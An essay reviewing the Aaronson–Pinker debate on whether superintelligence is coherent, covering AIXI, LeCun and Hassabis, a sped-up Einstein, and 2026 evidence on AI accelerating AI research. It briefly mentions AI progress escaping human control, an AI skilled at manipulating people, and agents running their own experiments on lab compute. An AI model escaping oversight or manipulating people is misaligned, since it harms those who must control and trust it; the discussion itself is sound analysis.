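Aaronson wrote that in 25 years he had heard people bring up the theorem at least 50 times, though never theoretical computer scientists, and that it had not once clarified the matter under discussion. He objected that we almost never care how an algorithm does in a uniformly random world. Counting all eight patterns equally amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides each morning whether the bus is late, in which case nobody can learn anything from Monday and Tuesday. The real world has a great deal of structure,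 and he said that brains wouldn't work either without it.

A little structure is enough to break the tie. Suppose the two steady patterns, always late and always on time, each have a probability of one in four, and the other six share the remaining half equally. "Same as Tuesday" is then right two times out of three, and "opposite of Tuesday" one time out of three. After two late days in a row, predicting a third is right three times out of four.

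A commenter called Milk and Cigarettes objected that we don't know in advance what structure the world has, so we have to treat all possibilities alike. Aaronson answered that a uniform distribution is itself a very strong assumption, and we know it's false. GPT-3 and DALL-E had already exploited many of the world's regularities, yet the objection would equally imply that they couldn't work.

He also pointed out that "uniform" has no single meaning. Someone with no idea where on Earth they are might assume that every latitude is equally likely, which gives them a one in three chance of being within 30 degrees of a pole. If they assume instead that every square mile is equally likely, the chance is about 13%. One can even spread the probability uniformly over the computer programs that might have generated the world. Random coin tosses are far more likely to spell out a particular short program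 than a particular long one, so this choice favours simple worlds, where learning works.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* adds that the theorem applies to the world's entire research community, if we treat its scientists and their equipment as one system, yet that system invents things all the time. A machine that could do everything the research community does would not violate the theorem, and few people would hesitate to call it superintelligent.

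Milk and Cigarettes had a second argument, which I think is the more interesting of the two.

A superintelligence would share the world with other agents, who could exploit whatever it assumed about the structure of its problems. Someone who controls the bus and knows that a forecaster always guesses "same as Tuesday" can make the forecaster wrong every week. This is a real weakness, but exploiting it reliably requires predicting the forecaster's guesses. For a powerful system, that takes about as much computing as the system itself uses. The forecaster can also toss a coin and still get half of its guesses right.

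Nolan gave the best reply to Aaronson, keeping the theorem's lesson without relying on the theorem itself. He set aside random worlds and considered only the problems that people would want a superintelligence to solve. Some methods, such as evolution or preferring simple explanations, may do better than others on all of these problems, he argued, but they are too inefficient to be much use. Efficient methods each exploit a particular kind of structure and bring quick gains that later level off. On this view, progress is a long series of separate tricks. Nolan still expected that a small number of AIs, as "an incrementally developed kludge of enormous proportion", would eventually be more general than humans in everything we care about.

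That position is serious and may be true, but no theorem supports it. It is a forecast about how much the useful tricks have in common. Accepting it also means abandoning Pinker's conclusion, because a kludge that is better than people at everything they care about would be a superintelligence by the usual definition.

Antoine Deleforge, another reader, thought the theorem was a minor part of Chollet's essay. Chollet's main point was that a mind depends on its surroundings. He thought that scientists do much of their thinking with the help of colleagues, computers, notes and notation, and that our environment now limits us more than our brains do. A reader called red75prime replied that humanity built most of that environment for itself, and saw nothing to stop a superintelligence from doing the same.

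### A formula for general intelligence

Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, a standard for how an ideally intelligent system would behave. John Lawrence Aspden replied in the June thread that AIXI is one. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and the 2007 paper by Legg and Hutter turns it into a measure of intelligence.

Their informal definition is an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Pinker's definition is nearly the same, except that he writes "a goal in an environment". They make their definition precise by having an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy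 is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment rewards different things. The goal comes from outside the agent, and the same agent can face any number of goals, so Pinker's second premise is part of the setup.

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

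where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter require to be at most 1. K is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

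Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. In the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other, while agent B's is 0.5 and 0.9. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and B's is 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.091. A is more intelligent by this measure, even though B has the higher unweighted average.

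Swapping the two complexities without changing the agents lowers A's score to about 0.053 and raises B's to about 0.128, so B is now more intelligent.

A score that sums over infinitely many environments can't be calculated exactly, but Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards does better, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where humans would rank, but suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are quite specialised for processing sensory input.

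AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across them. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test, a task they called "not straightforward".

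Legg and Hutter pointed out that no-free-lunch arguments don't apply to this measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. They allowed that someone might prove a similar limit for agents that a real computer can run, but they knew of no such result.

So Pinker was wrong that nobody had outlined a normative model. But he might not accept this one as an account of intelligence, since it describes only what an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter say they wouldn't mind if an agent got its score from a huge table of ready-made answers. Pinker thinks of intelligence as a mechanism, and a table like that has hardly any mechanism. The measure specifies what would count as having general intelligence, which makes the concept coherent in roughly Aaronson's sense. It still isn't coherent in Pinker's sense, because the measure doesn't identify a single real phenomenon.

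### How much depends on the starting assumptions

The measure's main weakness is that it allows the complexities in the example to be swapped. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and nothing in the theory determines the reference machine. Mathematicians usually disregard this because switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But the swap in the example reversed the ranking by changing each complexity by only two bits.

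Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives every computable environment some weight, as the theory requires, but gives a lot of weight to a world in which any departure from one particular routine leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the routine, it sees just what it would see if there were no such punishment, so it never gets evidence against its belief. It could only find out by breaking the routine, which it expects to be ruinous. AIXI with this prior will therefore stick to the routine unless it expects the routine to bring almost no reward.

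The routine can be a poor one. If it predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than random guessing.

The scores are just as unstable. Some choices of reference machine put AIXI close to the bottom of the scale. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score close to the top if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

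This is much better evidence for Pinker's view than the no-free-lunch theorem, although neither he nor his supporters seem to have used it. It means that nobody can rank agents by general intelligence without first deciding which environments matter more, and Pinker had insisted that intelligence makes no sense until someone specifies the environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the same part of the theory for a different reason. It supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as a reason for these particular weights.

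The result is limited because these absurd rankings come from contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. Allowing only natural machines would exclude them, but nobody has worked out what makes a machine natural. One could require that a machine be able to imitate some standard machine with a short program, but choosing the standard machine raises the same question.

The problem also mostly affects agents that act. An agent that only predicts a sequence makes a limited number of extra mistakes if its machine is badly chosen, and then predicts as well as any other, because it keeps receiving evidence whatever it believes. An agent that acts can avoid the experiences that would correct it, so the remedy is to make it explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a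 while as if it were true. Exploring can be dangerous, though, because some mistakes are permanent.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI had much the same argument in public. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. He said humans are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He had been saying similar things for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in which he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason.

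Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models approximate such a system. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, as well as science and the 747.

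LeCun and three co-authors took the argument further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess compared with a computer, and they think we call him good only because we judge by human standards. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

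Hassabis's appeal to what is possible in theory is weak. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable given enough time and memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. The relevant measure is how quickly a system learns new things with the resources it has. But the tiny-sliver argument against him is no better. Nearly all possible problems are like the coin-tossing bus company, with no pattern to find, and failing at them does no harm. Carlsen's losses to computers don't show much either, since a system can be general without being the best at anything. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is the strongest point on either side, because it is about how far human abilities have actually carried over to problems humans did not evolve to solve.

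Goldfeder and colleagues also review the popular definitions of AGI and reject them all. They argue that definitions based on human abilities fail because those abilities aren't truly general, and that Legg and Hutter's fails because no finite system could do well across all computable environments. They support the second objection with the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure. Their point about finite resources holds without the theorem, but a measure can be useful even if no system can achieve the maximum score.

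In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. This is a sensible goal, but it is hard to see how it differs, apart from the name, from what Gauthier meant by a generally intelligent system in 2022. Most people would also call it a superintelligence. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, but others would use that term for the system he recommends building, so at least this part of the dispute is about words.

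Hassabis and LeCun's disagreement about the concept is also a poor guide to what they expect of particular machines. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both said today's large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Later that year, their views differed again. The Decoder described Hassabis as seeing humanity in the foothills of the singularity, the point at which AI progress would escape human control or understanding. LeCun still maintained that language models weren't intelligent, arguing that real intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without any prior training, an ability that isn't tied to a particular goal or environment.

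## Would an Einstein running a thousand times faster count as superintelligent?

Legg and Hutter tried to capture general intelligence in a formula, but Aaronson offered an example instead of a definition. In his June response to Pinker, he imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said in any situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later.

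The figures are about right. Einstein published the two theories in 1905 and 1915. At a thousand times his speed, a year of thought would take just under nine hours, and ten years would take less than four days. In one calendar year, the machine would do a thousand years of Einstein's thinking, all at his mental peak.

### From one brain to a community

Aaronson argues from premises Pinker already accepts. If thinking is computation, a program that simulated Einstein's brain neuron by neuron would have Einstein's ideas. Faster hardware would speed up the program, and anyone with one copy could make more.

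Nobody has the data for such a simulation. Aaronson remarks that we might have had it if the pathologist who took Einstein's brain from the hospital had used cold formaldehyde instead of warm. The missing data doesn't affect his argument, which is meant to show that a superintelligent machine is possible, not how to build one. If he had imagined an AI with better ideas than Einstein's, a sceptic could have replied that no such mind can exist. A sceptic can't say that about a mind as capable as Einstein's, because Einstein existed.

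The speed-up is less certain than Aaronson suggests. He wrote that if an AI Einstein is possible, a thousandfold faster one is too, but a computer that can carry out a computation can't necessarily do it quickly. Chips do have some speed to spare, since a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and a chip takes billions of steps in that time. But the more detail a simulation needs, the less of that advantage remains. Bill Benzon, who commented under the post, pointed out that over a hundred chemicals help carry signals between neurons, and asked whether a simulation would have to get their levels right at every connection. Aaronson agreed that a full simulation sounded "horrendous", and added that it would need a body and surroundings too. But he thought that anyone who called it impossible had to name an ingredient that a computer can't simulate.

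That answers Benzon on whether the simulation is possible, but not on how fast it would run. If it had to track individual molecules, it might well run slower than the original brain.

Aaronson imagined Einstein in a comfortable simulated study and, to give him something to think about, let him talk to human physicists, who could do experiments for him. An experiment that took them a month would feel to him like more than eighty years. Aaronson then added an AI John von Neumann, an AI Ramanujan, an AI Jane Austen and an AI Steven Pinker, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves and each other. He thought they would quickly become the predominant intellectual force on earth and leave humans with little to do except understand and carry out their ideas. He conceded that they would still have physical limits and could not achieve just any goal, but he still considered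 them superintelligences.

### Penrose's alternative

Aaronson told sceptics that they had only two options. They could accept that a superintelligence running on a digital computer is possible in principle, or they could agree with the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate.

Penrose's reasons come from Gödel's theorem, which says that if a consistent system of mathematics is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, then there are true statements about numbers that the system can't prove. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their brains must be doing something other than computing. He suspects that microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside neurons, use an undiscovered effect in which gravity makes a quantum system settle into one definite state, and that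 no computer could calculate the outcome. One reader hoped that quantum computers might then help. Aaronson replied that they wouldn't, because Penrose's effect is supposed to be beyond them as well.

Aaronson also thought Penrose's position was inconsistent. Penrose says his argument is about what machines can do, not only what they experience. But when asked about a machine that gives all of a mathematician's answers by looking them up in a gigantic table, he replies that it wouldn't really understand the answers. Aaronson said that anyone who falls back on inner experience could just as well say that no AI will ever enjoy the taste of strawberries, without bringing in Gödel.

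James Cross, another reader, proposed that consciousness depends on wave-like processes in the brain, perhaps in its electromagnetic field, and that simulating them wouldn't reproduce it, just as simulated rain isn't wet. Aaronson replied, borrowing a comparison from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, that simulated multiplication is still multiplication. He left open whether consciousness is more like rain or multiplication. The answer makes no difference for the sped-up Einstein, because whether a theory of gravity is correct doesn't depend on whether its author is conscious.

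The choice between Aaronson and Penrose is therefore fair if the question is whether a computer could produce what Einstein's brain produced. But Pinker never doubted that it could, so the choice isn't a problem for his position. One can believe that such a machine is possible and still deny that it would be superintelligent. Aaronson himself listed this position when he argued with Ernest Davis later in the thread. He said that anyone who held it disagreed with him only about wording, which didn't interest him much.

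### Was Einstein an Einstein?

Pinker said that Aaronson had brought up Einstein to put off defining superintelligence. He objected that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons unless it submitted to a world government. In Pinker's view, a machine that gave such advice in seconds would not be superintelligent.

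Mateus Araújo replied that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in every field, and that finding both theories of relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. But Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, so Pinker is right that a lone Einstein wouldn't meet it.

This is presumably why Aaronson's example includes other geniuses besides Einstein. Joshua Zelinsky argued in the comments that they already meet the objection, because a group can include someone good at each subject. That answers only part of it, because a faster Russell would still recommend the ultimatum, only sooner, and the community would have to decide whether to listen to him. It would have more time to argue the matter out but could still reach the wrong answer.

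Pinker next complained that the AI of 2022 wasn't even heading towards an artificial Einstein. Einstein visualised physical situations and manipulated equations, whereas the approach in 2022 would be to train a network on billions of physics problems with their solutions and hope that it picked up the patterns. To illustrate the difference, Cross described how Einstein, at sixteen, imagined travelling at the speed of light with a mirror in front of him and wondered whether he would see his reflection. The mathematics came about ten years later. Cross asked whether an AI could compute something like that. Aaronson answered that a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein would have to be able to, but that nobody knew whether any AI that people can build would. He thus more or less granted Pinker's point, which is an objection to the idea that GPT-3 was on the way to superintelligence. The thought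 experiment about a faster Einstein doesn't depend on that idea.

### Does speed help with a search that grows exponentially?

Pinker's most technical objection was that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly make a difference.

Suppose a theory consists of a hundred yes-or-no choices, such as whether a force gets weaker with distance. There are then 2^100 possible theories, or about 10^30. A machine that tested a billion every second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Since 1,000 is roughly 2^10, the faster machine can try every combination of only about ten more choices in the same time, for example 50 instead of 40.

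Pinker concluded that scientists make progress by searching the tiny fraction of possible theories where the true ones are likely to be, and that this takes quality of thought, not speed.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because nobody had proposed testing all the theories one by one. The simulated Einstein is assumed to be exactly as good as the real one at finding shortcuts, and differs only in speed. This is a good answer for relativity. The real Einstein found it in about ten years without testing 10^30 theories, so one running a thousand times faster would find it in a few days.

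It is a weaker answer for the rest of the millennium, because the shortcuts that led to relativity might not lead any further. The real Einstein, as Araújo put it, wasted decades on a hopeless alternative to quantum mechanics. Thirty years of such work would take the fast Einstein eleven days. A reader called Ilio suggested in July that an "Einstein 2.0" might produce all of the original's results in three milliseconds and then spend hours questioning Bell's theorem, which rules out the kind of quantum theory Einstein had hoped for.

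Aaronson admitted that Einstein at his peak, given a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, might not come up with much more than he actually did. But Aaronson considered this a radical belief, not a sensible default. Einstein's late career is weak evidence either way, since he was getting older and had cut himself off from the most productive part of physics. A simulated Einstein wouldn't age, and his colleagues could tell him about later discoveries such as Bell's theorem.

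Aaronson could also have answered Pinker's question about quality by dropping the assumption that the AI is no better than a human, as he did in July. He argued that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy budget all limited the size of the human brain, and that evolution didn't optimise it for subjects like algebraic number theory, which didn't help people survive. It would therefore be surprising if the brain were anywhere near the best that physics allows. That seems right, but it gives up the main advantage of the Einstein example, which is that it assumes nothing more capable than a person who has already lived.

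### Davis's physicist and Jane Austen

Davis imagined the same speed-up applied to a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejects special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. A thousand times faster, he would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Yet Einstein and Planck were surely not a thousand times more intelligent than he was, and they might not even have scored higher on an IQ test. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with genius, so we can't trust our intuitions about a faster Einstein either. He was willing to grant that a faster Einstein would write the great papers of 1905 within a day and develop general relativity within a week, but he didn't think anyone could be confident about how much more he would achieve.

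Douglas Knight asked why one shouldn't just say that Planck was worth a thousand ordinary physicists. One could, but this would measure the value of Planck's results, and a thousand ordinary physicists might still never have produced them.

Aaronson replied that the Einstein example was perhaps unfortunate if it suggested he believed in lone geniuses. He asked Davis to picture the whole community instead. In his scenario, someone clicks a button and gets a Pulitzer-worthy novel, clicks again and gets another, and then gets a paper good enough for a top computer science conference. He asked whether Davis thought this was impossible, possible but never going to happen, or going to happen but still not superintelligence.

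Davis didn't pick one. He said that the word does matter, because it encourages people to think of intelligence as a single quantity that exceptional people have a lot of, and he doubted that the qualities of mind behind Austen's novels and Ramanujan's mathematics had anything in common. He also said that a faster Austen might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes in 1813, but the next click would not necessarily have produced *Emma*, let alone *Middlemarch*, because a great novel comes out of a lifetime of experience.

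Aaronson answered by supposing that the simulated Austen does write *Emma* and then a thousand unknown novels. A jury of literary scholars, who grew up in a library that lacked only Austen's books, judges the new novels without knowing which are which and finds them as good as the real ones or better. He asks whether we would then call her superintelligent. That is a fair question, and most people would surely say yes. But the scenario assumes that she writes the novels, and Davis argued that speed alone wouldn't produce them.

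In the same thread, a reader who signed as Milk and Cigarettes made Davis's point more strongly than Davis did, by quoting a passage Hofstadter had written years earlier. Hofstadter wrote that every mind has a style that amounts to a rut, and that Mozart could not leave the "Mozart rut" and anticipate Chopin. If so, a Mozart who composed for a thousand years might only produce much more music in his own style.

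Over several centuries, human culture has repeatedly moved past old ways of thinking, mainly because new people grew up with different influences. Copies of the same few geniuses would not give each other such fresh perspectives. Aaronson's community would probably also need a steady supply of new minds, each living its own life at high speed. This is compatible with the computational theory of mind, but such a machine would be closer to a simulated civilisation than to a fast physicist.

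Davis wrote that if one filmed the whole of human history and played the tape at a thousand times the speed, everything would happen a thousand times as fast, and he asked why that would matter. Little would change if everybody sped up together, but in Aaronson's scenario the people outside the computer don't speed up. They would see a thousand years of someone else's intellectual history go by in one year of their own, which would matter to them a good deal.

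### Waiting for experiments

That history might still stall for lack of facts. Pinker wrote that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." He pointed out that someone has to build the particle accelerators, launch the space probes and run the clinical trials, and that the data come in "at a rate set by the world". Scientists also use their results to decide which theories to try next, so slow experiments slow down the thinking too.

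Simple arithmetic supports him. If a fraction *s* of a project's time goes on things that nobody can hurry, and the rest becomes a thousand times faster, the project takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/1000 of its original time. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

| Share of the time that nobody can shorten | Overall speed-up | A ten-year project now takes |
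|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 times | under 4 days |
| 0.1% | about 500 times | about a week |
| 1% | about 91 times | about 40 days |
| 10% | about 9.9 times | about a year |
| 50% | about 2 times | about five years |

If a tenth of the time a project takes is fixed, even infinitely fast thinkers can speed it up at most tenfold. For a drug that has to go through years of trials, the fixed share is large, so a community of Einsteins would spend most of the time waiting.

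It is hard to say how much waiting for data would slow a fast thinker. Araújo argued that a lack of ideas, rather than data, has often held physics back. By his account, special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which physicists had by 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years early. General relativity also needed some geometry, which requires no experiments, so it could have come 53 years early. He may overstate the case a little. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the medium that light was supposed to travel through, and without that result people in 1862 would have had less reason to believe special relativity. But astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, so a fast thinker could have checked general relativity, which does explain the drift, against existing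 data.

The fixed share can also shrink. People with more time to think can design an experiment that settles the question at the first attempt, or run fifty experiments at once. A reader called fred suggested that AIs could test their theories in simulated worlds. This works when the laws are known and the hard part is working out their consequences, as in designing an aircraft wing. It can't reveal a new law of nature, because a simulation contains only the laws built into it.

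Aaronson came to think that the debate about AGI was really about how much pure intellectual ability can change the world. He expected to see this tested in practice, and wondered whether the "thinking-and-learning-mills" in the data centres would run uselessly because they lacked material from outside. He proposed revisiting the question within ten years.

### What faster work has done so far

Four and a half years after the debate, there is some evidence, mostly from software. AI agents write code far faster than people, so it is possible to see what happens when one part of a job speeds up and the rest doesn't, though these agents are nothing like a community of Einsteins.

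Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms. Developers who used coding agents wrote a lot more code, but the firms didn't ship more software. A French article on what appears to be the same study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage*, explains why. Another person usually reviews code before it goes into a product. Requests for review nearly doubled, reviews took 49% longer, and the extra work used up all the time the agents had saved. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also calls review the next bottleneck.

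This is worse than the table would predict, because Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part's workload stays the same, and here the fast part added to it.

AI research is a more important case, because AI that speeds up the development of better AI could lead to very rapid progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about this, describes some observers who think fully automated AI research is coming and could make capabilities grow very quickly, and others who see AI in research as a mundane extension of earlier tools.

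Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Some parts of the research were being automated, but humans remained involved.

The following month the lab seemed to take a different view. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of the Gemini models, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In this case the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said on the lab's podcast that agents now control part of the lab's computing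 power and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini. The lab hasn't said how large that part is, and Kavukcuoglu still thought full self-improvement was far away.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab needs more and more help to keep a steady pace, and AI could be providing much of that help without the pace increasing. The October finding also covers the whole process from idea to finished model, while Kavukcuoglu may have had in mind the parts that AI does well. An executive talking about new products also has more reason to be enthusiastic than people writing a safety report. The October finding is better evidence about overall speed because it rests on an assessment rather than an impression. But it describes that autumn's models, and agents that run their own experiments could change the result.

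Pinker's general point has held up well so far, because making one part of the work much faster has not made the whole much faster. He was thinking of delays from accelerators and clinical trials, but in the software firms people were waiting for other people. Aaronson's community wouldn't have that problem, since its members could review each other's work at a thousand times human speed. Both kinds of delay probably matter in AI research, because a training run takes weeks however quickly somebody thought of it.

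A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a suitable formal language. In medicine, researchers still have to wait to see how patients respond. This difference may partly explain why AI systems have already solved famous open problems in mathematics.

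## Can "superintelligence" be recognisable and still be an incoherent idea?

Most people would call a machine superintelligent if it rediscovered relativity in a few days and then kept going. By July 2022 Pinker no longer really disputed this. In the text Aaronson published on 21 July, Pinker wrote that one could define "superintelligence", just as one can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and could even recognise it on sight. But he said this doesn't make it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". He added that he wasn't quibbling about the meaning of a word, or preparing to change his criteria if somebody built one.

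### Superman and the square circle

Pinker's main comparison was with Superman. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, enormous strength, X-ray vision, heat vision, cold breath and so on, and anyone would recognise a person who had them all. It doesn't follow that refugees from Krypton have an advanced physiology called "superpower", or that scaling up anabolic steroids, which do make people stronger and faster, would eventually turn an athlete into Superman. Machines already fly and see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the word "superpower" doesn't help explain any of them. Pinker thought we would almost certainly never meet a real Superman, because people made him up without any idea of how he would work.

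Aaronson replied that by "coherent" he had only ever meant that we could recognise something, which is a separate question from whether it can exist. By that standard, he said, two of Pinker's examples, a miracle and a machine that runs for ever without fuel, are coherent even though presumably neither can exist, while a square circle is not. He had understood Pinker to be saying that nobody could recognise a superintelligence, so he called Pinker's new position a big departure. He said he would look for a mind as far beyond John von Neumann in understanding and insight, not just in memory or speed at arithmetic, as von Neumann was beyond an average person.

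Pinker thought recognition was a poor standard for science because it is both subjective and hypothetical. He compared it to the American judge Potter Stewart declining to define hard-core pornography but saying he knew it when he saw it. By the same standard, Pinker said, he could claim that he would recognise a square circle. It would have four equal sides at right angles, and all its points would be the same distance from the centre.

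This is a good objection. One can check each of Pinker's two conditions with a ruler, but it takes a little geometry to see that no shape meets both. If a square has sides two inches long, the middle of each side is one inch from the centre, but each corner is about 1.4 inches away. So if having a list of things to check is enough to make an idea coherent, even a contradiction can be coherent.

Aaronson conceded that one could see the square circle as a perfectly clear concept that nothing can ever match, but he pointed out that people don't usually take a request for one that way. If a boss demanded a square circle by tomorrow morning, the employee would wonder what the boss really wanted. It might be four arcs that meet at corners, or a circle in a geometry that measures distance along a street grid, adding the blocks travelled east or west to the blocks travelled north or south. In that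 geometry, all the points one mile from the centre form a square standing on its corner. Until the boss explains, it is reasonable to call the request incoherent.

"Superintelligence" may be vague in this way, but the vagueness is easy to reduce. When a reader, Dan Staley, asked for a test about as simple as Turing's, Aaronson offered seven tasks, not all of them serious, and set the pass mark at three. The seven included proving the Riemann hypothesis, finding the true quantum theory of gravity, predicting the next year's major political and financial events, and compressing most of Wikipedia to under 50 megabytes. Another reader thought the compression task was provably impossible.

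Another reader, James Cross, worried that people might fail to recognise a really new kind of thought, much as apes would fail to follow human speech. Tests like Aaronson's mostly avoid this problem because they measure only results, and people can often check a proof they could never have found.

But the list also puts a proof next to a forecast and a theory of gravity, with no account of what ability they have in common. This illustrates Pinker's objection. In his rejoinder, he explained that he called superintelligence incoherent because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world".

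In the post, he had used "incoherent" differently, to mean "not physically realizable". An idea can be incoherent in one sense but not the other. A Swiss army knife exists, although nothing unites the blade, the corkscrew and the scissors except that someone put them in one handle. Perpetual motion is a single, well-defined phenomenon, but physics forbids it. Aaronson replied that nuclear bombs and computers corresponded to no actual phenomenon either when people first imagined them. His reply addresses the word "actual" but not "single", which I think matters more to Pinker's argument.

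### Four claims that get mixed up

To find out what Pinker was claiming, a reader called Ted offered him a list of claims from strongest to weakest. The strongest was that no possible exchange of text with a chatbot would deserve to be called superintelligent. A weaker one was that no computer program could be superintelligent, and a weaker one still was that the known laws of physics and the resources available on Earth rule it out. The weakest was that nobody can achieve superintelligence with today's training methods and hardware. Ted doubted all of them. He had thought Pinker held something like the strongest claim, and now thought Pinker had retreated to the one about physics and resources.

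Every item on Ted's list says that something is impossible. Pinker sometimes seems to say instead that the word has no meaning, in which case there is nothing to call impossible, and sometimes that people could build a superintelligence but won't. It is more useful to sort his statements like this:

| Claim | Where Pinker comes close to it | What his arguments do for it |
|---|---|---|
| The word has no meaning | In June he called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" | They show that some definitions are circular |
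| A superintelligence is logically impossible | He compares it to a square circle | Nothing, since he identifies no contradiction |
| A superintelligence is physically impossible | He compares it to a perpetual motion machine | They rule out a machine that knows everything, but not one that outdoes people |
| A superintelligence is possible, but nobody will build it | He compares it to a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner | They give some support, if every ability needs its own engineering |

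Pinker made the charge of meaninglessness in the essay that Aaronson published in June, where he complained that most accounts of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way", for example, leaves "smarter" undefined. But listing tasks avoids the circularity. In the July thread, Aaronson offered to ban the disputed words and talk about "zafflegak" instead. We would have zafflegak if machines outperformed people at every intellectual task on which anyone has ever judged people, even if the list ran to thousands of pages, and could quickly learn to do the same at any new task. Such machines may never exist, but the definition is clear enough.

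Aryeh Englander made a similar point without coining a new term. He described an AI at least as good as the best humans at long-term planning, research, engineering and manipulating people, which could also copy itself millions of times or think much faster than we do. He didn't see how calling "AGI" incoherent could make such a system any less likely.

A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible because doing useful work forever without fuel would create energy from nothing. Pinker doesn't name any law that a superintelligence would break. His June argument that no physical system can know everything is sound, but a machine could be far ahead of von Neumann and still be ignorant of a great deal. Pinker also believes that the brain computes, so he can't easily deny that a machine could match it. If physics does forbid superintelligence, the limit must lie just above the best human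 minds.

### Is the human brain close to the limit?

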